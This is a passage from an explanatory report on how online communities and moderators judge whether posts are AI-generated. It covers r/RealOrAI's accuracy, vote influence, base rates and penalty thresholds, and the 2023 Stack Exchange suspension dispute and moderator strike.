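|---|---|---|---|
| Really AI-generated | 95 | 24 | 119 |
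| Really real | 55 | 111 | 166 |
| Total | 150 | 135 | 285 |

The community was right about 206 of the 285 posts, or 72.3%. Answering "real" every time would have scored 58%, so the members have some skill. They caught 80% of the AI posts but also judged 33% of the real posts to be AI-generated. More than a third of the posts they called AI were real. Accuracy was similar for photographs, videos and digital art.

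Elmas points out that 72.3% is higher than the 62% in the "Real or Not" game and suggests that discussion helps. The comparison is a bit unfair because it sets a group's verdicts on one set of images against individuals' verdicts on another. Individual members of the same community are a better comparison. Elmas used language models to pick out comments that gave both a verdict and a reason, and 66% of those on GUESS posts were right.

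Going from 66% to 72% is a small improvement for a whole community. Threads on the subreddit average about 36 comments, including replies. If even 25 commenters had judged independently with 66% accuracy, the majority should have been right about 95% of the time. Three independent judges would achieve about 73%, close to the actual 72%. The comparison is rough because the two accuracy figures come from somewhat different sets of posts, but it suggests that many members are making the same mistakes.

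#### Growing suspicion

Over the year, the community also became more likely to misjudge real posts as AI, with the odds rising by about 16% per month. A rough calculation from this trend gives a false positive rate below 20% at the start of the year and above 50% at the end. The rise is statistically significant, but the exact monthly increase is uncertain because there were only 166 real posts.

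Meanwhile, the odds of recognising an AI post rose by about 14% per month, just short of statistical significance. The two changes roughly cancelled out. The paper's test found no significant fall in overall accuracy, although its introduction describes a decline. The mistakes shifted towards more false accusations and fewer missed fakes.

Elmas can't tell why this happened. Members may have come to expect more AI content. Generators also improved during the year, and submitters may have started choosing different material, such as real photographs that look especially fake.

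#### More reasons or better evidence?

For each post, Elmas took the majority verdict among comments that gave reasons, then sorted the posts by the number of such comments to see whether more of them led to better verdicts.

| Reasoned comments | Posts | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 65% |
| 2 (ties excluded) | 26 | 65% |
| 3 | 20 | 45% |
| 4 or more | 27 | 85% |

If three people judge independently and each is right 66% of the time, their majority vote should be right 73% of the time. The actual figure was 45%, and nine of the eleven mistakes were real posts judged to be AI-generated. Elmas explains that when most commenters lean towards "AI", two of them can easily outvote a third who is right.

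The samples are too small to establish that a forum needs four people giving reasons before it can trust the result. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 66% for three reasoned comments, and from about 67% to 94% for four or more. Posts with many reasoned comments may also differ in other ways, such as containing an obvious flaw that many people want to point out.

In a discussion, unlike a vote, one person who finds the original source can settle the question for everyone. Source checks appear in only 3.9% of the reasoned comments, but in 20.6% of the bot's short summaries of the community's arguments, which it has posted since February 2026. Elmas concludes that communities pick out the most useful evidence.

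Part of this increase is arithmetic. If every thread has six reasoned comments and each comment has a 3.9% chance of mentioning a source check, about 21% of threads will contain at least one mention. The same arithmetic should have made arguments about whether a scene is plausible far more common in the summaries too, but they rose only from 20.7% to 22.7%. So there seems to be some selection in favour of source checks. It's less clear that the members are responsible, since software writes the summaries.

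Source checks are particularly useful to the falsely accused. Of the reasoned comments that mentioned a source check, only 32% concluded the item was AI-generated, compared with 53% of all reasoned comments. But a mistaken source check could spread through a thread just as a correct one could. The study also doesn't show that threads with a source check reached better verdicts, because only 47 of the 821 summaries were for GUESS posts.

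#### How far the results apply

The study's true answers come from the submitters, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct. Only 37% of GUESS posts had a submitter's answer, and submitters who were sure of their facts were probably more likely to reply.

The posts are also unusual because people choose them for being tricky, and everyone who opens one knows that it might be fake. An ordinary painting in an art forum is probably easier to judge and less likely to arouse suspicion, so the 33% false positive rate shouldn't be applied to ordinary forums. But members of r/RealOrAI also practise, give reasons and often learn the answers, unlike most accusers elsewhere.

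### Early votes influence later ones

Commenters on r/RealOrAI can read others' opinions before giving their own, and Elmas didn't measure how much this affects them. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) notes in its review of research on crowds that social influence can make people's errors more correlated. If the first commenter calls a picture AI-generated, the next viewer may look for flaws they would otherwise have ignored.

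Experiments on ordinary votes show that a very small manipulation can have a lasting effect. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor worked with a news site where users could vote comments up or down. According to MIT News, they randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months. Because chance decided which comments got a planted vote, differences in the comments' quality can't explain the results.

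Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports that a planted up-vote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised comments' final scores by 25% on average. Planted down-votes had no lasting effect overall, because some people added down-votes while others voted the comment back up, and the two reactions cancelled out.

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit. For several months, a program picked new posts and comments and gave each one an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote. It recorded each item's score four days later, and the researchers subtracted the planted vote.

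| | After a planted up-vote | After a planted down-vote |
|---|---|---|
| 93,019 posts | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| 96,486 comments | No significant gain in the average | 37% lower |

On Reddit, unlike on the news site, down-votes had a lasting effect. Glenski and Weninger think the difference comes from how the sites order their content. Reddit shows popular posts and comments first, so an early vote changes how many people see an item and then vote on it. In a long discussion, Reddit initially shows only the top 200 comments, and one down-vote may push a comment out of view. The news site sorted comments by time, so visibility matters less there, and Taylor concludes that people's opinions really changed.

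There is a lot of variation behind these averages. Most Reddit comments never got any votes, and a few extremely popular ones strongly affected the mean. The experiments are also more than a decade old and measured whether people liked something. Someone who upvotes a joke because others did may be harder to sway on whether a photograph is real.

Still, the mechanism is worrying for anyone accused on Reddit. More people will see an accusing comment if it gets an early up-vote or two, and fewer will see the painter's denial if it gets an early down-vote. After a few hours, the accusation may look like the settled view of hundreds of people when most of them were reacting to the first few. People don't seem to notice this, as Glenski and Weninger cite a survey in which Reddit users said that social influence had little effect on their votes.

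One possible remedy is to hide earlier opinions until people have given their own. Glenski and Weninger describe research by Wu and Huberman that compared a platform showing earlier ratings with one that hid them until the user had voted. Where people could see the ratings, opinions ended up either neutral or polarised, and new ratings reinforced the old ones. The r/RealOrAI bot partly does this by withholding its score for twelve hours, but the comments stay visible.

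### Why flags are not votes

In the crowds discussed so far, people could give either answer. The r/RealOrAI score, for example, counts people who think a picture is real as well as those who think it's AI. With flags, users can only report a picture as AI. Someone who thinks the hand-painted knight is obviously human work has no button to press, and neither does someone who never wondered about it, so the moderator sees only the complaints.

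The number of flags depends on how many people saw the work, what share of them suspected AI, and what share of those reported it. Only the share who suspected AI depends on whether the work looks AI-generated, and the size of the audience can easily outweigh it. The share of suspicious viewers who report is probably tiny, since reporting takes more effort than voting and few people even vote. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) estimates that only 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on the items they view.

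Suppose the knight becomes very popular, while an AI-generated castle on the same forum is barely noticed. The numbers are invented:

| | Hand-painted knight | AI-generated castle |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers | 200,000 | 1,000 |
| Viewers who suspect AI | 10,000 (5%) | 600 (60%) |
| Share of suspicious viewers who flag it | 1% | 1% |
| Flags | 100 | 6 |

The knight gets 100 flags and the castle gets six, although 95% of viewers don't suspect the knight and most correctly recognise the castle as AI-generated. If the forum automatically hid anything with 20 flags, it would hide the human painting and leave the AI picture up. A moderator who started with the most-flagged items would also look at the wrong picture first. Counts of accusing comments, and of people who call an account a bot, have the same problem.

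Dividing the flags by the number of viewers would help only if suspicious viewers were equally likely to report both pictures. The knight would then have one flag per 2,000 viewers and the castle one per 167. The method fails when three hundred followers of a rival illustrator flag the knight, because those flags all come from a single misleading comparison. If the correlation between the followers' judgements is 0.9, the formula counts all three hundred as about 1.1 independent judges.

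A forum could instead ask 50 randomly chosen viewers whether each picture is AI-generated, before showing them any comments. If they answered like the viewers in the table, about two or three would say the knight is AI-generated, and about 30 would say the castle is. This takes more work than counting flags, and it would still give the wrong result for a painting that most people misjudge.

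## What share of accusations is wrong, and when is accusing justified?

On r/RealOrAI, 37% of the community's accusations were wrong. That share could be much higher on other forums, even if their members are just as skilled, because it also depends on how much of the content is AI-generated. Where AI content is rare, most accusations based on appearance will probably be wrong, and only very good evidence can justify a harsh penalty. Weaker evidence can justify a mild penalty where AI content is common.

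### From error rates to precision

Call the base rate *b*, the recall *r* and the false positive rate *f*. Out of all the judged work, a share *b* × *r* is AI-generated and accused, and a share (1 − *b*) × *f* is human-made and accused. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

This applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. The base rate is the probability that a post is AI-generated before the verdict, and the precision is that probability after a verdict of "AI".

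The counts in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* give a recall of 80%, a false positive rate of 33% and a base rate of 42%, so the formula gives a precision of 63%. If the same people judged 1,000 posts on a forum where only 5% were AI-generated, they would catch 40 of the 50 AI posts and wrongly accuse about 315 of the 950 human ones. Only 40 of their roughly 355 accusations, or 11%, would be correct.

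The same calculation is easier in odds, meaning the probability that a post is AI-generated divided by the probability that it isn't. A verdict of "AI" multiplies the odds by *r*/*f*. This factor is only about 2.4 for r/RealOrAI, 31 for the five experts in Russell and colleagues' first round (93% recall, 3% false positive rate), and 800 for a hypothetical judge with 80% recall who wrongly accuses one human author in a thousand.

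| Base rate | Precision: r/RealOrAI | Precision: one expert | Precision: imaginary judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 24% | 89% |
| 5% | 11% | 62% | 98% |
| 10% | 21% | 78% | 99% |
| 25% | 45% | 91% | more than 99% |
| 42% | 63% | 96% | more than 99% |

Most accusations can be correct even when AI content is rare, because the false positive rate matters most. If 5% of posts were AI-generated and r/RealOrAI's members caught every one, the share of their accusations that were correct would rise only from 11% to 14%. If they instead cut their false positive rate to 3%, that share would rise to 58%.

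It's hard to show that anyone is as accurate as the imaginary judge, though. Someone would have to judge about 3,000 human works without a mistake to establish with 95% confidence that their false positive rate is below 0.1%, whereas each of Russell and colleagues' experts judged 150.

### How much content is AI-generated?

The most useful estimates for text come from Pangram, a company that sells detection software. Its browser extension scans the posts people scroll past, and users can choose to share the results. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports on about a million posts of at least 50 words from spring and early summer 2026. Pangram classified 11.6% of top-level Reddit posts as AI-generated and 98.1% of replies as human. According to The Decoder, the AI-generated share was higher for longer posts. It was 30% for LinkedIn posts of up to 250 words and 41% for longer ones, compared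 with 3% and 13% on Reddit.

These figures rely on Pangram's own software, which the company says wrongly flags about one human text in 10,000. They also reflect what Pangram's users see. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, calls them a lower bound in 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, because people who install a detector are more likely to block accounts that post AI content. *Machines in the Crowd* (2025) cites an older estimate that about 2.5% of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024 were AI-generated. The methods differ, so how much the share has grown since then is uncertain.

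*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 11.6% on the best-connected sites and 27.5% on the most obscure ones. However, a Pew Research Center study described by Fortune (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on only 10% of pages collected a month earlier. Pew looked only at English pages, which should have made its figure higher, since Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. The estimates probably differ because the studies define AI text and handle detector errors differently.

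Pew reported the share of pages that a detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for false positives and misses. They did this partly by checking how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text. Moderators need the same correction to estimate how much of a forum's content is AI from the share of posts that members suspect. The r/RealOrAI community called 53% of the scored posts AI when 42% actually were. With the same false positive rate, it would call a third of the posts AI on a forum with no AI content.

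No comparable platform-wide figures exist for images and video. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, searched four platforms in August 2026 for words such as "flood" and "war". AI labels appeared on 19% of results on Instagram, 11% on TikTok, 5% on YouTube and 1% on X. Many AI posts have no label, so these figures probably understate the share of AI content even for those topics.

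In music, the answer depends on whether you look at uploads or streams. Wendel (2026) writes in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that the streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. But these tracks account for only 1 to 3% of streams.

The table below shows what some of these base rates would mean for judges with the error rates of r/RealOrAI and of Russell and colleagues' experts. Those error rates come from other material, so the table only illustrates the effect of the base rate.

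| Pool | AI share | Precision: r/RealOrAI | Precision: one expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit replies | 1.9% | 4% | 38% |
| Streams on Deezer | 2% | 5% | 39% |
| Top-level Reddit posts | 11.6% | 24% | 80% |
| Web pages | 24% | 43% | 91% |
| Long LinkedIn posts | 41% | 63% | 96% |
| Deezer uploads on a peak day | 50% | 71% | 97% |

A forum's rules also affect its base rate. Pangram classed 23.9% of the long articles on X as fully AI-generated and another 22.9% as a mixture of AI and human writing. A forum with similar content that banned any use of AI would have nearly twice the base rate of one that banned only fully generated articles.

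### Accusers don't pick posts at random

The calculations so far assume that people judge every post, or a random sample. In practice they scroll past most posts and look closely at a few. If they have a good reason for choosing those few, the base rate among them can be much higher.

Suppose 5% of a forum's posts are AI-generated, but the share is 30% among posts from new accounts that post dozens of times a day. At r/RealOrAI's error rates, 51% of members' accusations would be correct if they examined only posts from those accounts, compared with 11% if they examined all posts.

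This works because the posting pattern is separate evidence. Somebody who singles out a painting because it looks too smooth, and then calls it AI for the same reason, has counted one clue twice. At a 5% base rate, a second, fully independent verdict of "AI" would raise the probability from 11% to 23%, while one that just repeats the first would leave it at 11%.

Choosing posts by their appearance also raises the false positive rate, because the human-made pictures chosen are the ones that look artificial. This may partly explain the high rate on r/RealOrAI.

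People can also correctly sense that a post is misleading but wrongly conclude that it is AI-generated. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) examined posts on X that users had marked as misleading through Community Notes, the site's crowdsourced fact-checking system. Only 16.3% of the image entries and 12.8% of the video entries involved AI-generated media. Most of the rest were authentic images or videos with misleading descriptions. Someone who assumed that a flagged image was AI-generated would usually have been wrong.

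Popular posts attract more accusations, but popularity isn't a consistent sign of AI. On Deezer, AI tracks make up a much smaller share of streams than of uploads. But among the misleading image posts on X, Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI images were about one and a half times as common in the most viral 1% as in the whole set.

### The cost threshold

Suppose a moderator estimates that a post is AI-generated with probability *p*. Whether to act also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let C1 be the harm from acting against human work, and C2 the harm from failing to act against AI work, counting only what the action would have prevented.

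If the moderator acts, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C1, because acting is only a mistake if the work is human. If the moderator does nothing, it is *p* × C2. Acting is better when

(1 − *p*) × C1 < *p* × C2

which rearranges to

*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If wrongly accusing someone is as bad as missing AI-generated content, the moderator should act when the probability that the content is AI-generated is above 50%. If a wrong accusation is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 90%.

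The next table applies this to three penalties. The harm values are invented, and one unit is the harm done by leaving up a single unlabelled AI post. A wrong label does about one unit of harm, a wrong removal does four, and a wrong ban does 95. C2 is higher for the ban because a ban also stops four further AI posts that the account would have made. The last three columns give the lowest base rate at which a verdict of "AI" from each judge would justify the penalty.

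| Penalty | C1 | C2 | Threshold | r/RealOrAI | One expert | Imaginary judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 | 1 | 50% | 29% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Removal | 4 | 1 | 80% | 62% | 11% | 0.5% |
| Ban | 95 | 5 | 95% | 89% | 38% | 2% |

At the base rate of 11.6% for top-level Reddit posts, a verdict as unreliable as r/RealOrAI's wouldn't justify even a label. An expert's verdict would justify a label and, just barely, removal. Only the imaginary judge's verdict would justify a ban.

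Readers who disagree with these estimates of harm can substitute their own. A penalty is justified when the odds that the accusation is right exceed C1/C2, the harm of a wrong accusation divided by the harm of a miss. After an r/RealOrAI-style verdict on that Reddit post, the odds are about 0.3, so a penalty is justified only if a wrong accusation does less than about a third as much harm as a miss. For a long LinkedIn post, the odds are about 1.7, so a penalty is justified even if a wrong accusation does one and a half times as much harm as a miss.

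Labelling content as AI-generated may warrant more than 50% confidence that the label is correct. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people were less willing to share headlines labelled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were true or written by humans.

A public accusation is a kind of penalty, because it can damage the author's reputation and influence everyone who reads it. A mistaken private flag does much less harm, provided the moderator really checks the post. It can therefore be reasonable to flag a post on a suspicion too weak to justify a public comment.

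The rule is hard to apply in practice because nobody has measured these harms, and people may put the wrong probability into the formula. An accuser who feels 95% sure can't simply use 95%, because people who never learn whether they were right are often overconfident.

The rule also adds up harms to different people. The harm from a missed AI post is spread over everyone who sees it, while a wrong ban falls on one person, who may lose far more than any of those readers. Anyone who thinks a forum shouldn't punish innocent members to spare others some annoyance will want a higher threshold.

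The accused may also struggle to correct the mistake. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) draws on cases that journalists and human rights workers sent to forensic experts. It concludes that proving something is authentic is far harder than finding signs of AI. It also reports that people's mislabelling of authentic content as AI is growing even faster than AI manipulation, but gives no counts.

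### When misses are expensive

A moderator whose forum is filling up with AI posts could object that one unit per miss is much too low, and there is good evidence for this on some platforms.

The harm can be financial. Wendel reports that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks on Deezer in 2025 were fraudulent. Deezer doesn't pay royalties on the fraudulent streams it detects, but any it misses take money from a pool shared with human musicians. Undetected fakes can also mislead many people. Rijsbosch and colleagues found 43 deepfakes (realistic fakes of people, places or events) among 400 posts from searches on sensitive topics, and only 14 had an AI label. The deepfakes in their full sample with a known view count had a median of 160,000 views. Some showed fabricated war footage.

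On discussion sites, the harm from AI content is mostly lost time and attention. Spero calls it "a tax on readers' time". *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company introduced the button after blocking billions of automated comment attempts in a few months.

Misses may also encourage more AI posts. Wu and colleagues ran a detector on 995,629 LinkedIn posts and compared posts by the same author. Posts got about 1.5% more reactions and comments for every 0.1 increase in their AI score, which runs from 0 to 1, mostly because the AI-assisted posts were longer and had fewer links. People who increased their AI use gained 5.6% more engagement per post and posted 10.7% more often. The study can't show that AI caused these changes, but someone who saw the same pattern in their own posts would have a reason to keep using AI.

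It's less clear that all of these posts harm readers, who reacted to them more. An engaging AI story still defeats the purpose of a forum where people come to practise writing, but failing to spot an AI post may do almost no harm on a site where people just want useful advice.

The strongest argument for a looser standard is that a strict one may leave a ban unenforceable. If moderators only act on a confession or an obvious leftover such as a pasted chatbot reply, anyone who edits their AI text a little can avoid removal. We can compare three policies on two forums with 1,000 posts each. The strict policy catches 10% of AI posts and never removes human work. The loose policy removes every post that judges with r/RealOrAI's error rates call AI. As before, a missed AI post counts as 1 and a wrong removal counts as 4.

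| Policy | Total cost with 100 AI posts | Total cost with 800 AI posts |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 800 |
| Strict | 90 | 720 |
| Loose | 1,208 | 424 |

On the first forum, the loose policy removes 297 human posts to catch 80 AI ones, which is far worse than doing nothing. On the second, it is clearly the best of the three, although it still removes a third of the human posts. So the objection is right when AI content has taken over a forum. But given the harm assumed here for each kind of error, the loose policy beats doing nothing only when more than 62% of posts are AI-generated. None of the estimates above is that high, including the one for long LinkedIn posts. If a miss did as much harm as a wrong removal, the threshold would be 29%.

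Forums flooded with AI posts have options besides lowering the standard of proof. Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations, which is milder than deleting them, and says removing them or cutting off payments would need careful consideration. Moderators can also limit how often new accounts may post, which doesn't require deciding who wrote anything. According to PPC Land, Reddit's spam policy effectively removes accounts that generate replies in bulk, but Pangram warns this only catches the lowest-effort content. An AI-written post from an account that posts once a week would get through, and moderators would still have to judge it on its own evidence.

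## What did Stack Exchange find when it examined its bans for suspected AI use?

In 2023, the company that runs Stack Exchange tried to check its volunteer moderators' decisions after they had suspended large numbers of people on suspicion of posting AI-generated answers. It found that the AI detectors of the time were far too unreliable for its sites, and that suspensions fell much more heavily on users in some countries than in others. It never established how often the moderators themselves were wrong, but it still told them to stop the suspensions, and many went on strike.

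### The emergency ban

Within days of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, people were posting its answers on Stack Overflow, the busiest site in the network. On 5 December, the available moderators banned the practice. Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026), an updated version of their announcement, still gives the original reasons. The answers were often wrong but looked good, it took an expert's close reading to spot the errors, and people were posting thousands of them. The moderators thought they could only keep up by "dealing with users, rather than individual posts", so they would punish people for using AI even when the post itself was acceptable.

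Stack Overflow's moderators called the ban temporary because they didn't think a few volunteers had the right to impose a permanent one. Other users voted overwhelmingly for it, and the company let each site make its own rule. The company also allowed the moderators to suspend people for 30 days on a first offence, instead of giving the usual warning.

### Testing the detectors

On 29 May 2023 the company privately told moderators across the network to stop using detectors as evidence and to stop suspending people for AI-generated content in general. Stack Exchange (2023) published the full text two months later.

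The main evidence was a test on posts written before ChatGPT's release, which the company treated as human work. Detectors flagged 32% of them as AI-generated, plus or minus 6 percentage points. The false positive rate rose to around 50% when a flag from either of two detectors was enough, and was still about 12%, plus or minus 7 points, when several detectors had to agree.

The company later estimated that about 2.5% of Stack Overflow's answers were AI-generated in early 2023. With that base rate, we can work out the best precision each rule could have had, assuming that it caught every AI answer:

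| Rule for calling a post AI-generated | False positive rate | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two detectors says so | 50% | 5% |
| One detector says so | 32% | 7% |
| Several detectors agree | 12% | 18% |

The company was right that nobody should suspend people based on a detector's result alone, but it understated its case. It confused the false positive rate with precision, describing the 50% as the share of flags that could be wrong. On Stack Overflow, about 95% of the posts flagged under the first rule would have been written by humans.

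The company's expectation that adding more detectors would help little was less well supported. If two detectors each misjudge 32% of human posts independently, both would be wrong on about 10% of them, which is close to the 12% in the test. A third independent detector would reduce this to about 3%. But the company also cited research in which detectors unanimously misjudged about 19% of texts by non-native English speakers, and adding detectors helps much less when all of them misjudge the same people's writing.

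The false positive rate also depends on the score above which an answer is labeled "AI". In a second test, on 500 older answers, one detector wrongly flagged 18% at a threshold of 0.5 and about 8% at 0.9. The company wanted a rate of at most 2%, which it reached only at 0.9975. A detector set that strictly may miss most AI answers. Detectors have improved since 2023, so these rates should not be applied to current ones.

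### Why did some countries get more suspensions?

The company also compared each country's suspensions for AI use with its level of participation. Pakistan had 3.6 times as many as expected, Bangladesh 2.7 times and India 1.75 times. The United States had 0.6 times as many, and Britain, Sweden and Australia were also below the expected rate. The company blamed the detectors' errors on non-native English and said it didn't believe moderators were consciously biased.

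A user objected under the published text that some countries may simply have more ChatGPT enthusiasts. Stack Overflow's 2023 developer survey lends this some support, since 83.6% of respondents from India used or planned to use AI tools, the highest share of any country. But the survey covered AI tools in general, and someone who uses one to write code doesn't necessarily paste its answers into a forum.

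The suspension figures can't separate the two explanations. Imagine two countries with 10,000 answerers each, where moderators suspend 600 people in the first and 100 in the second, the same six-to-one ratio as between Pakistan and the United States. The split between right and wrong suspensions is invented:

| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| If AI use differs | 570 right, 30 wrong | 70 right, 30 wrong |
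| If error rates differ | 70 right, 530 wrong | 70 right, 30 wrong |

The company would see 600 and 100 either way. Pakistan could also have both more AI use and more false accusations.

The company could have tested for bias by showing moderators answers from before ChatGPT, with the dates hidden, and checking whether they suspected Pakistani authors more often than American ones. Any difference would have been error, since none of the answers were written with ChatGPT. The company ran this kind of test on detectors but not on moderators. Makyen, a moderator who later helped negotiate the settlement, wrote that such bias would be important to stamp out if it was real, and that only the company had the location data to investigate it.

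### Admission as the only proof

The company ruled out relying on moderators' own judgement as well as on detectors. It argued that users had "honed their instincts" about what ChatGPT sounds like using signals from bad detectors.

The idea is that someone pastes a suspicious answer into a detector, which labels it "AI". After this has happened a few times with stiff, formal answers, they start to judge such answers to be AI without the detector. If the detector was wrong about those answers, they will go on making its mistakes after they stop using it. This is plausible, because the Czech readers in Milička and colleagues' experiment learned a lot from correct feedback, and false feedback could presumably teach people false rules just as well. But the company offered no evidence that this had happened to its moderators, and at least some of them had decided within about two weeks that detectors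 were unreliable.

Under the new rule, moderators could accept only a "freely given" admission by the author as proof of AI use. They could not ask for one or trick anyone into it. Even a statement that a user had used ChatGPT might not count unless the user said they had used it on this site or for this post. The only exception was text obviously left over from a chatbot, such as a sentence about its knowledge cutoff date, which counted as an admission. An answer posted suspiciously fast could prompt a moderator to check its quality but could not justify a suspension. The company also ended the 30-day suspensions for first offences.

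Because this policy requires a confession, it protects innocent users but misses most AI use. It also punishes only the users who are honest about using AI.

The company pointed out that moderators could still suspend people for repeatedly posting poor answers, whether or not AI wrote them. Judging answers by their quality is fairer to the accused, because other people can check whether an answer is wrong. But an expert has to read every answer closely, and the moderators had introduced the ban because they didn't have enough experts to do that.

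### The strike

The public version of the policy, posted on 30 May, called for "a very strict standard of evidence" before suspending anyone. It didn't mention that suspensions for AI use were to stop almost completely, and moderators weren't allowed to publish the private version. Moderators announced a strike on 5 June.

The two sides gave very different figures for the strike's size. Zoe, a Stack Overflow moderator, told the developer news site DevClass that 15 of the site's 24 active moderators had joined. The company told DevClass that 11% of moderators across the network had stopped some of their work. The company's figure was 22% by the time IT Brew published *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow*. These numbers are compatible because the network had 538 moderators, many of them on small, quiet sites. A volunteer-run spam filter also shut down,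 and another moderator, Mithical, told IT Brew that spam often stayed up for half an hour or more.

The strikers mainly objected that the company's evidence showed bias in detectors but not in suspensions. Zoe said that they looked at patterns in users' behaviour alongside other signs, and that most of their methods didn't involve detectors, "precisely because they're unreliable". In *Dear CEO, please stop disparaging the moderators in the press*, Mad Scientist similarly complained that the company's statement to journalists treated using a detector and suspending someone as if they were the same thing.

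It's not clear how much the moderators relied on detectors. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* describes the sites with bans as combining detectors with moderators' judgement. The company accepted that detectors weren't the only tool, but said detectors had helped moderators develop some of their other indicators.

Suppose a moderator suspends someone only if a detector flags the answer and two other clues are present, each of which occurs in 10% of human answers. If the three signals are independent, the false positive rate is 0.32 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.3%, so a bad detector can be part of a fairly good procedure. But if the same formal English triggers all three, the true rate could be many times higher.

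### Were the suspensions wrong?

On 7 June, two days into the strike, Stack Exchange published an analysis of the suspensions. Among people who posted three or more answers on Stack Overflow in a week, the share that moderators suspended within three weeks rose from about 0.4% before the first-offence rule to 6.6% after it.

Stack Exchange thought AI answers had fallen from about 700 a week early in the year to fewer than 100. But it calculated that if the about 110 people suspended each week had posted three AI answers each, there would have been at least 330 a week. It concluded that many of the suspended people must have been innocent.

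This is the company's best argument against the moderators, but it has several flaws. The 330 isn't a minimum, because one AI answer was enough to get someone suspended. If each of the 110 people had used AI for only one answer, the total would be 110, which is close to the company's own estimate.

The estimate is also shaky. The site automatically saves a draft a few seconds after a writer stops typing, so a pasted answer tends to leave fewer drafts than one typed on the site. The company estimated how many answers came from ChatGPT by comparing the number with many drafts to the number with few. If people who feared suspension began editing their AI answers after pasting them, the estimate would fall even if AI use didn't. The company had also checked the measure partly against the number of posts that moderators acted on in the early months, so it was relying in part on the moderators'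 early verdicts to argue that their later ones were wrong.

When users appealed a suspension, staff could normally verify the moderator's reasons, but in many of the AI cases they couldn't. That is a problem for the person appealing, though it doesn't necessarily mean the suspension was mistaken. Under internal guidance that came to light during later negotiations, staff were almost never to contact moderators about their decisions. Some of these suspensions may have looked baseless because nobody had asked the moderators for their reasons.

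The company also worried about the suspensions' effect on participation. The number of people posting at least three answers a week had fallen by 42% since ChatGPT's release, although plenty of questions remained unanswered. Suspensions may have contributed, but ChatGPT gave people other reasons to leave, and one answerer blamed worse questions. *Unraveling the Impact*, a study of the Stack Overflow ban, suggests that first-time contributors became less common after it. False accusations may have put off some of the missing newcomers, while others may only have wanted to post ChatGPT's answers.

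The company eventually acknowledged that the share of false positives might be small. It couldn't list any known mistakes because it assumed that people, including its own staff, can't tell AI answers from human ones well enough. But the two sides disagreed about whether moderators could tell.

The moderators couldn't determine how often the accusations were correct either. During the negotiations, one of them went through users' replies to moderator messages and found roughly a hundred posts whose authors had confirmed using AI. This proves that some accusations were correct, but not what proportion, because the moderator looked only for confirmations, and users who denied using AI could have been innocent or lying.

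### How trust broke down

The moderators might have taken the evidence more seriously if they had trusted the company. Wu, Ajmani and colleagues analysed 2,070 messages about the dispute and interviewed 14 current and former users, moderators and employees for *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (2025). They conclude that the AI policy triggered the strike but that its causes went back years.

Many participants brought up 2019, when the company removed a well-known moderator without warning and for unclear reasons, and several others resigned in protest. They also complained about vague announcements and about changes the company pushed through against users' wishes. A former moderator said that if the AI problem had come up in 2015, "I don't think a strike would have occurred."

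The secrecy of the May instruction fitted this pattern. Moderators learned that the company considered their work inaccurate and possibly biased, but they couldn't examine the data or discuss the text with users. One commenter wrote after the text's release that the policy came close to calling them "racist robots". The company had said explicitly that it didn't suspect conscious bias, but that evidently did little to reassure them.

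The study probably gives more weight to the strikers' side. Wu, Ajmani and colleagues searched for messages with keywords such as "strike", and recruited partly through a chat server that moderators had set up during the dispute. The interviews also took place more than a year later. So the study is good evidence of why committed members were angry, but it doesn't show how the average user felt or whether the suspensions were accurate.

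### The settlement and the current rules

Negotiators for the two sides announced an agreement on 2 August 2023, and the organised strike ended five days later. It scrapped the admission-only rule. Moderators could again remove a post based on one strong indicator (a sign that practically never occurs in human writing) or several weaker ones. Users would get a warning first and a suspension only if they continued. Staff would ask moderators for their reasons in unclear cases, and moderators would get at least seven business days to comment on binding new policies.

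The company also agreed to test how well moderators recognise AI content. That September, it showed them screenshots of answers without the question or any information about the author. Moderators objected that they normally use both. In November, some of them ran their own test, much closer to the real task, on a mock site where participants could see the question, the timing and the author's other posts. Neither test could show how many of the earlier suspensions were wrong, because both used posts that the organisers had picked or generated.

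As of July 2026, Stack Overflow still prohibits all use of generative AI in posts, including to reword a user's own answer. Its help page *What is this site’s policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence* says that moderators will probably delete such content and may issue a warning, or a suspension for repeated offences. The company has meanwhile been experimenting with its own AI answers on other sites. According to DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*, these stay hidden until community members have checked and edited them.

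Under the settlement, the list of indicators is secret so that people can't use it to disguise AI text. A user who is warned for something they wrote themselves therefore can't look up which features of their writing led to the warning.

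## Who is wrongly suspected, and what does suspicion cost them?

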